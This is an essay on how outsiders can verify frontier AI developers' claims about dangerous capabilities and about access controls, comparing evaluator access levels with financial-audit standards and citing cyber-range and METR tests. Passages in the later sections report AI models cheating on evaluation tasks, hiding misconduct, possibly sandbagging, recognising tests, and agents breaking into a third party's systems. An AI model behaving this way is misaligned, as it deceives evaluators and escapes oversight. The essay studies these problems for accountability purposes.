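# What outsiders can verify about AI capabilities and about the controls on access to them

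## Two ways to argue that a model is safe to release, and who checks them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI train large AI models and sell access to them through chat products and APIs (interfaces that let other people's software send requests to a model). A model that can help a student troubleshoot a virology experiment might also help somebody build a weapon. So before a release, these companies test for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to give useful help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They then publish a document, usually called a system card or model card, explaining why they think the release is safe enough.

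Such explanations argue either that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, or that it can (or might) but the company keeps that ability away from people who would misuse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), calls these the "inability" and "red teamed" safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. To argue inability, the developer writes tasks that stand in for the real harm, sets a score at which misuse becomes plausible, and shows that the model stays below it. Safeguards are then unnecessary. In the red teamed case, testers attack the safeguarded system as a misuser would, and the developer cites the difficulty they had as evidence of safety. Real attackers may put in far more effort than a test team, so Shah and colleagues would give the team advantages, such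 as full knowledge of the safeguards. Testers can measure how difficult it is to reach the dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk still needs research. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would let the developer argue inability again, though they describe this as technically elusive so far.

The statement that a model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon is a capability claim. It concerns the model itself, which is a fixed file of numbers, so anyone else with access to that file can rerun the tests. Access controls are everything a developer puts between a capable model and someone who would misuse it: filters, monitoring, identity checks, account bans and incident response. A statement about how those controls perform over time in the live service is an operational claim. Most of the evidence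 for it is in the company's records, because it concerns what happened in the company's service over weeks or months.

### One request on its way through the controls

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for help getting an order of dangerous DNA past the screening that synthesis companies run. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code on its own, classes such requests as weaponization, with no likely legitimate use. Together, that card and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describe most of the steps the request would go through. Both companies describe these steps in more detail than the resulting records, many of which readers have to infer from how such a system must work.

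Access control starts with the account. An ordinary user may give little more than contact and payment details, but some customers go through an identity check to get fuller answers. Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy, then exempts it from some of the filtering. OpenAI announced a similar programme for work such as biodefence. This step produces an application file and a list of exempt accounts.

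A separate model, the input classifier, then screens the request for dangerous content. OpenAI built its classifier in two tiers. A small, fast classifier passes anything about biology to a slower reasoning model, which places it in a written taxonomy of biological threats. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses. The record of this step would include the message's score or label, the threshold in force at the time, and whether the system blocked the message.

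If the request gets through, the model may still refuse. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponization requests and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both medical and weapons applications. A refusal is probably recorded only in the conversation, so counting refusals requires searching the transcripts. If the model answers, an output classifier screens the answer and can block it, which adds another label to the log.

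A slower review follows. Anthropic's offline monitoring has more time and computing power per conversation than the live classifiers, so it catches more, but it cannot stop anything in real time. It lets the company estimate how often the live classifiers fail, within the limits of its retention and privacy rules. OpenAI adds human reviewers with expertise in biological threats. They record a verdict on each flagged conversation, and some verdicts lead to a ban. The ban leaves an entry in an enforcement database, presumably with a reason. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from returning under another account, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

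The last step is incident response, which matters most when the request succeeded through a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Both companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because they expect someone building a weapon to need help over a long period, which OpenAI estimates at weeks or months. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, partly by generating many variants of the attack and training on them. This response produces an incident report, test results and a new version of the classifier.

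The developer holds nearly all of these records. The user has a transcript, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak for a reward has a copy of the report. Where another company's cloud hosts the model, that company may hold some of the records; Anthropic mentions "some technical implementation differences" in how its offline monitoring works across such environments. Even the developer can only estimate the miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that a classifier lets through, because the classifier didn't flag those requests at the time.

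### From "not capable" to "safeguarded"

Until the spring of 2025, developers relied on the argument that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it judged the model to be far enough below the company's threshold, which is significant help to people with basic technical training in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but it "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had done clearly better on tests such as virus acquisition, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic said it did not settle the question before release because evaluations take longer the closer a model gets to the threshold. In its shorter announcement,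 it added that starting early let it refine the protections before it needed them.

OpenAI followed in July, treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that each model improves only a little on the one before, and that enough small improvements will reach the threshold. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 in August. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, that model had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios to reach an early-warning level. Further study was needed to determine whether it had reached the threshold itself, and meanwhile the company relied on added safeguards and "an internal safety case".

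xAI was blunter. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), updated on 20 August, the company described biology capabilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines". On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems in virology, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71% against 22% for human experts. xAI responded with filters against biological and chemical weapons requests across all its products.

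Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not found that their models had dangerous capabilities, but they had stopped claiming to know that the models lacked them. This seems a sensible precaution, but it also means that a company can release a model without settling whether it has those capabilities, and much of the model's safety then depends on whether the safeguards work.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, gave the change its name. The companies had made the older argument, that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, but Stein-Perlman thought they had not shown it to be true. On the new safeguards, he thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence of robustness, though not a full safety case. He wrote that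 Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing, and that xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how well they worked. He thought the better safeguards seemed adequate if enabled, but wrote that "it's unclear whether they're implemented all the time".

OpenAI wrote in its system card that its protections cover 100% of the agent's production traffic, and it put the "system reliability" of both monitoring tiers above 99.9%. These are operational claims, and the figures come from OpenAI's own systems. An outsider who sends a dangerous request and sees it blocked learns only how the system handled that request on that day.

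Outsiders can see when a classifier blocks a harmless answer, because it happens on the user's own screen. A reader replied to Stein-Perlman that Claude Opus had stopped mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, apparently because the answer had just mentioned "biological monitoring". When a classifier misses a real attempt at misuse, the only outsider who sees it happen is the person who made the attempt.

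Stein-Perlman considers misuse through the API a fairly small and tractable problem compared with misaligned models and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who steals the weights can skip every step described above. Security against theft is no easier to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 post about OpenAI's release, called a claim to have implemented the company's "High" security controls "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

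### Astra and the "Critical" level

The move has since reached cybersecurity, where it went further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, has a level called "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later.

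The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a test led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file.

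This time OpenAI affirmed the capability instead of saying that it "cannot rule out" the capability. The argument for release therefore rests on the safeguards, which are refusal training, classifiers, offline detection, and stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits also block some legitimate defensive work, which OpenAI acknowledged.

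The published numbers cover only part of this. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak evaluations target only one layer, the model itself, without the classifiers that run in production. OpenAI judges that the layers together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company also believes, from retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into a third party's systems. That may well be right, but to repeat the test an outsider would need the safeguards as they stood then and a record of what the agents did.

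### Who does the checking, and with what access

Several bodies test models from outside:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests both models and safeguards.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the legal duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.
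- METR is a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, including sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test.
- SecureBio specialises in biological risk and helped create the Virology Capabilities Test.

How much any of them can establish depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) both sort access by how far into the system it reaches. The table's column on classifiers follows Charnock and colleagues, and its last row comes from Brundage and colleagues.

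| Access | What the evaluator can do or see | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and examine the answers | Switch them on or off during a test |
| Grey-box | See part of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | See how they respond to each request and answer |
| White-box | See all internal activity and, in the fullest form, the weights | Inspect and test them directly, apart from the model |
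| Outside-the-box | Consult documents, source code, training data and logs | (not specified) |

The boundaries between types of access are not fully settled. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box access. The lack of logs in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy matters more here. They wrote it for capability tests, and its lists of access and information don't include logs of live traffic, which an operational claim depends on.

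Most evaluators have had black-box access for days or a few weeks, on terms the developer sets. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also let UK AISI see the safety monitors' reasoning and the text of the policy they apply. As of January 2026, the most extensive access known to Brundage and colleagues consisted of API tests, some internal documents, the models' written reasoning, helpful-only versions, one staff interview and private assurances from the company on specific points. Some evaluators have since begun to work inside the companies.

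## What counts as verifying a claim from outside

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their definition doesn't specify how much the verifier may take on trust, which is most of the difficulty with AI companies. Under a stricter and more useful definition, an outsider has verified a claim when they have reached a justified verdict on it without having to take the developer's word on the point at issue.

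Every evaluator trusts the developer about something, but can still verify a claim if the trusted point isn't the one in dispute. A team that runs a virology test through an API trusts that its requests reach the model named in the system card. The team can settle a dispute about how well that model answers by testing it and stating the model's identity as an assumption, but the test score doesn't help settle whether customers get the same model. Verification can also show that a claim is false, and either verdict needs good evidence rather than certainty.

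### Four grades of evidence

The strongest evidence comes from repeating the test, which accountants call reperformance. An evaluator who doubts xAI's figure of 71% for Grok 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test can ask the model the same questions and grade the answers. The new result can still be wrong, for instance if the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), but it doesn't depend on the developer's account.

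Many claims can't be tested this way. A developer might say that last quarter it banned 95% of the accounts its reviewers flagged within a day of flagging them. An outsider can't rerun last quarter, so they need records, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on who chooses the records. With access to the original enforcement database, an evaluator can draw their own sample of flagged accounts and look up when each ban took effect. Copies of fifty cases picked by the developer's staff are much weaker evidence. They can show that some accounts were banned within a day, but not what share, because the staff may have left out the slow cases. The weakest evidence is an executive's signed statement that the 95% figure is correct.

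Financial auditors make similar distinctions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents as more reliable than copies. Auditors who rely on information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. They may choose specific items to examine, but they can't project the results to the rest. The same limit surely applies when the company chooses the items.

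Under the same standard, asking staff questions is never enough by itself to conclude that a control works. An archived PCAOB standard treats management's written statements as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. Accepting a signed statement isn't verification by the definition above, though the statement may be worth having if the signer can be punished for lying.

Original records are also imperfect evidence because the developer's own systems wrote them. A log that omits failures looks the same as the log of a service that never fails. An evaluator can partly check for omissions by sending test requests through the ordinary service, without telling the developer which requests are tests, and then looking for them in the log.

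### Refuting a claim and confirming it

It is often much easier to show that a claim is false than that it is true. If a developer says its model cannot give useful help with a certain attack, one good demonstration refutes the claim, but even a hundred failed attempts don't confirm it, because better prompts or tools might have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest sample audit conclusion: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This means that the auditors failed to refute the claim within three weeks. When a developer says that its model *can* do something, confirming the claim is easier than refuting it, because one success is strong evidence that it is true.

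Claims about rates are harder to confirm and harder to refute. OpenAI put the reliability of its monitoring above 99.9%. Suppose this means that the monitors run properly on at least 999 of every 1,000 requests. A single missed request wouldn't refute that. Five misses in a random sample of 1,000 would count strongly against it, because if the true miss rate were one in 1,000, fewer than one such sample in 200 would contain five or more misses.

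To support the claim, an evaluator could look for a run of requests with no misses. If the true reliability were only 99.9%, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* random requests would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about *n* = 3,000. So roughly 3,000 requests without a miss would support the figure at the usual 95% confidence level, which isn't many for a service of this size. But the requests have to be a random sample of the real traffic, and only the developer can draw one. An outsider who sends 3,000 requests of their own learns only how the monitors handle that outsider's requests.

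### Honest error and deception

Logs are good evidence for finding accidental failures, but poor evidence if staff are trying to hide a failure. Suppose a classifier stops running on one route into a service for a week and nobody notices. An evaluator who reads the logs could find the gap, and the engineers would presumably be glad to hear about it. But if managers knew about the gap and wanted to hide it, staff could fill in the missing entries or steer the evaluator towards a different week.

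The PCAOB's *AS 2401* requires financial auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, "whether due to error or fraud". But according to older PCAOB wording, a properly planned audit may still miss fraud, because people collude, withhold or falsify documents, and managers can override controls that appear to work. Auditors also don't always follow the rules. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an October 2022 statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes inspections in which some auditors had responded to fraud risks only by asking questions.

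Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so firms that specialise in auditing them could easily become just as dependent on a few clients.

To catch deception, evaluators need evidence that the company can't easily shape. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and offering protected channels and rewards to whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

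### Whether a control is well designed and whether it worked

A control can be well designed and still fail in use, because somebody switches it off, forgets to apply it to a new product or ignores its alerts. Accountants have separate reports for how a control is designed and how it works in use. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant reports on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Cloud and payroll providers, for example, get these reports to show their customers.

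Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) describes two types of report. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's description matches what exists and whether the controls are suitably designed, meaning they would meet the criteria if they operated effectively. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls did operate effectively, along with the accountant's tests and results. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management must also assert in writing that the controls "operated effectively throughout the specified period".

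Auditors writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, give an example of a Type II test in which the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked each one's access and documented it. An evaluator could test account bans in much the same way, sampling from the list of accounts that reviewers had decided to ban. This would show whether the developer carries out its decisions, but it would miss misusers whom no classifier or reviewer flagged, because they aren't on the list.

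Most of what AI developers publish about their safeguards is closer to Type I. A system card describes the layers of safeguards and reports how they performed in tests before release. OpenAI's claim of full coverage is about safeguards in operation, but it comes without tests by an outside auditor.

An ordinary SOC 2 report wouldn't fill the gap, because its five categories don't include preventing misuse of a model. Management also chooses the report's scope, its type and the length of the period it examines, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and there was no generally accepted minimum period when the article appeared. The report is restricted to readers who know the system well enough to interpret the findings.

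The profession is now adapting these reports to AI. KPMG expects revised SOC 2 criteria to cover AI. The Journal of Accountancy reports that a certification for AI systems and agents, developed with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the certification pairs SOC 2 examinations with technical testing that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from a larger market, but also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement.

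Desai mainly criticizes the accord that the White House released in September 2026. It calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether developers' controls work, but it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standard to test against, and no period of operation under that standard to examine.

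### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two honest, competent audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
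| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take sophisticated work to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
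| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
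| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. Either of the top levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for companies that train frontier models, so I doubt cost is the main obstacle.

 

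In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. Fortune (2026) likened this level to the outside evaluations that developers already use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if there was investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' intellectual property. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

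The date for AAL-2 has passed. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still said that AI safety claims relied entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had chosen. "Entirely" seems too strong, since government institutes also test models, but they too depend on the companies' cooperation. The evaluators now embedded in some companies may come closer to AAL-2.

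For access controls, the biggest change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can switch classifiers on and off and attack them, which tests their design, but mostly takes the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor can also find gaps between policy and practice, but only in the areas sampled. Brundage and colleagues include logs of training and testing in the typical access for AAL-2, but don't mention logs of customer traffic.

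### Three hard cases

So far, capability claims have looked like the ones outsiders can verify and operational claims like the ones they can't. Some claims don't fit.

Suppose Anthropic withdraws Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and somebody later doubts that it was as far below the CBRN threshold as the company judged. The company's judgment is a capability claim, but outsiders can't rerun the tests. The same is true of a model that a company only uses internally, and Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might keep certain dangerous systems in-house. In both cases, outsiders have only records and signed statements unless the company gives an evaluator access. It can do that for as long as it keeps the weights, even years later, and the evaluator might have better tests than existed at release.

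If a developer publishes a filter in full, including its weights, but keeps the traffic private, anyone can run the filter, measure its errors on their own examples and search for ways around it. Outsiders can therefore verify much about this access control without the developer's help, but not what it does in the service. That depends on the threshold in force, which customers are exempt, which requests reach the filter and any changes to its configuration since publication. Developers also have a reason not to publish a filter, because attackers could use it to practise.

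When a developer says that it blocks its service in a certain country, it makes an operational claim that people there can test by trying to connect. Volunteers could try every hour for a year, without warning, and keep their own record of the results. One successful connection would refute the claim that the block never fails, while a long run of refusals would support the claim that it rarely fails, at least for ordinary connections. The refusals wouldn't show that the block stops people who disguise their location or buy access through a reseller.

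The more important division is between a fixed object that a tester can hold and a process that the developer runs over time. Model weights and published filters are fixed objects. The handling of millions of private conversations is a process. A country block is also a process, but anyone who tries to connect gets direct evidence of the result, so the developer doesn't control all the records.

Evaluators who disagree about a fixed object, such as an unchanged model, can test it again, although the verdict may change as people find better ways to use it. An outsider can test a process only as it runs now. The PCAOB warns that observing a procedure gives evidence only about that moment, and that people may act differently when watched. The best available evidence about earlier periods is the original records, if the developer kept them.

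This division roughly matches the one between capabilities and access controls, but a sentence in a system card can fall on both sides. "Our classifier blocks requests for help with biological weapons" might mean that a particular version blocked 98% of a test set in March, which an evaluator with a copy of the classifier and the test set could check next year. It might also mean that the service blocked such requests from March to December, which the evaluator would need the logs to check.

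## Rerunning capability tests

An outside evaluator checking a capability claim follows much the same steps as the developer. The access outside teams had to GPT-5 is a useful example because OpenAI described it in some detail in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

### The steps of an outside test

The evaluator first needs the right version of the model. OpenAI gave the teams secure access to early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. It also shared some of its own test results so the teams knew what improvements it was seeing.

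Next, the evaluator removes whatever would stop the model from trying. If a model refuses to plan a virology experiment, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have planned one. The teams working on cybersecurity and biosafety therefore tested GPT-5 with and without its safety mitigations, and a panel of experts tested biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that it turned off the model's cyber classifiers because they would have blocked the behaviour it wanted to measure.

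Evaluators should use tasks that the model hasn't seen. A model may have memorised the answers to a published test, and a developer can train a model to do well on one. Private tasks avoid both problems, but a developer that stores its API traffic gets a copy of them as soon as the evaluator uses them. When testing teams needed it, OpenAI agreed not to keep any data from their tests.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. The evaluator writes prompts, connects the model to software that lets it run commands and see the results, and decides how many attempts it gets and how long each can be. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens in an attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them.

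The scoring method can also change the result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent that worked on a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. An evaluator who relied on the automatic tests would have rated the agent much more capable than an evaluator who read the code.

Finally, the evaluator compares the result with a threshold. This step takes the most judgment, because a threshold describes harm in the world and a test only produces a score. OpenAI's biological threshold concerns help for novices, but the company used a panel of experts. It asked them to rate how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and another panel could rate the same answers differently.

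### The December 2026 test of the Astra models

AISI published the clearest recent example of an outside capability test on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one, so a model had to find a way in that the designers didn't know about.

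AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
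|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an unrelated fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which shows that it can do the task reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

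The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, which is right for a capability test but means the results don't describe the public service. The range had automatic defences but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no cloud systems or real users. The small size probably both helped and hindered the models, since a smaller network has less to search but also fewer ways in.

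AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore weak evidence that the models could have broken in from outside, but much better evidence that they could take over the network once inside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

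AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". That level concerns attacks on well-defended targets, and one could reasonably object that a network nobody is watching isn't well defended. Even so, the results make OpenAI's claim considerably more credible. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out this level. A company might also gain from making its model sound formidable, but AISI is a government body and reached the same view using its own range and tasks.

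Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, ran GPT-6 Astra on tasks that use real software and hardware. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are evidently only a rough guide to which challenges are difficult for models.

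### Why failures prove less

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but it may still be able to break into such a network. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is true of the results of every test of this kind.

Some failures are due to chance, and running more attempts largely solves that problem. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all of three attempts about a third of the time, but all of ten attempts less than 3% of the time.

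More attempts don't help when the same obstacle, such as a low token limit, spoils all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its twelve successful runs used that many or more. In its April results for The Last Ones, AISI had limited most attempts by some older models to 10 million tokens. With that limit on Zero Energy, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes would probably have been recorded as failures, even though the model was the same. This is called under-elicitation, and evaluators can easily make this mistake when they don't know how much effort a task takes.

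For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps a model completed against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million, so readers can see whether the model was still making progress when its budget ran out. Counting steps also distinguishes a failed attempt that got halfway from one that got stuck at the start. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22.

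In its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead treats test scores as rough upper bounds on what a model can do in practice, because AI agents rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks. The agent whose code failed manual review is one example. METR also expects agents to improve fairly smoothly, which makes a large hidden ability less likely.

The two views are compatible. Better elicitation would raise many scores, while the messiness of real-world tasks lowers performance. The first effect is more worrying when an evaluator claims that a model lacks an ability, because someone planning an attack can spend months improving their prompts and tools, and can choose the target that suits the model best. The model therefore needs to fall well short of the threshold, by enough to cover any elicitation the evaluator didn't think of.

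### When a model cheats on the test

Evaluators sometimes can't decide which attempts to count as successes. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

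When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

There are arguments for all three. Marking the run as a failure seems natural, since the model didn't do the task as set. But a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly, in which case the lowest figure understates its ability. And in a hacking test, finding a way around the rules might be exactly the skill the evaluator is worried about. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

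It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it is only partly an outside verification, because OpenAI supplied those scores for its own model.

### Sandbagging and test recognition

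Testers who use better prompts and larger budgets are assuming that the model is trying to do well. A model that sandbags does badly on purpose, and its failures may look just like those of a model that lacks the ability. A developer could also cause such failures by training a model to do badly on certain topics when it seems to be in a test.

Evaluators have mostly responded by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI gave several of the GPT-5 teams direct access to this text, partly so they could look for sandbagging. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and also revealed many cases of cheating.

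This check works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. METR tested that in 2025 by giving models questions that they could not realistically answer without a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice. This is encouraging for long tasks, because a model deliberately failing a fifteen-hour attack would probably have to plan in its reasoning how to fail convincingly. It is less encouraging for multiple-choice questions, because deliberately picking a wrong answer may take no written reasoning.

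A model might also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. This makes failures harder to interpret, because a model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in the two. Recognising a test doesn't imply sandbagging, since the model may try harder instead. A success still demonstrates the capability even if the model recognised the test. For example, the Astra models took over AISI's network whether or not they realised that it was a simulation.

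METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI and METR could detect its cheating and its attempts to hide misconduct, they would probably also detect something worse. A later model that seemed better behaved could be a reason for concern, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says that settling this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

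Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, is a more forceful remedy. Training the model on correct solutions to similar tasks directly reinforces good performance, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. This training also helps evaluators draw out abilities the model isn't hiding. Evaluators need either the model's weights or a developer willing to run the training, along with a lot of computing power and expertise.

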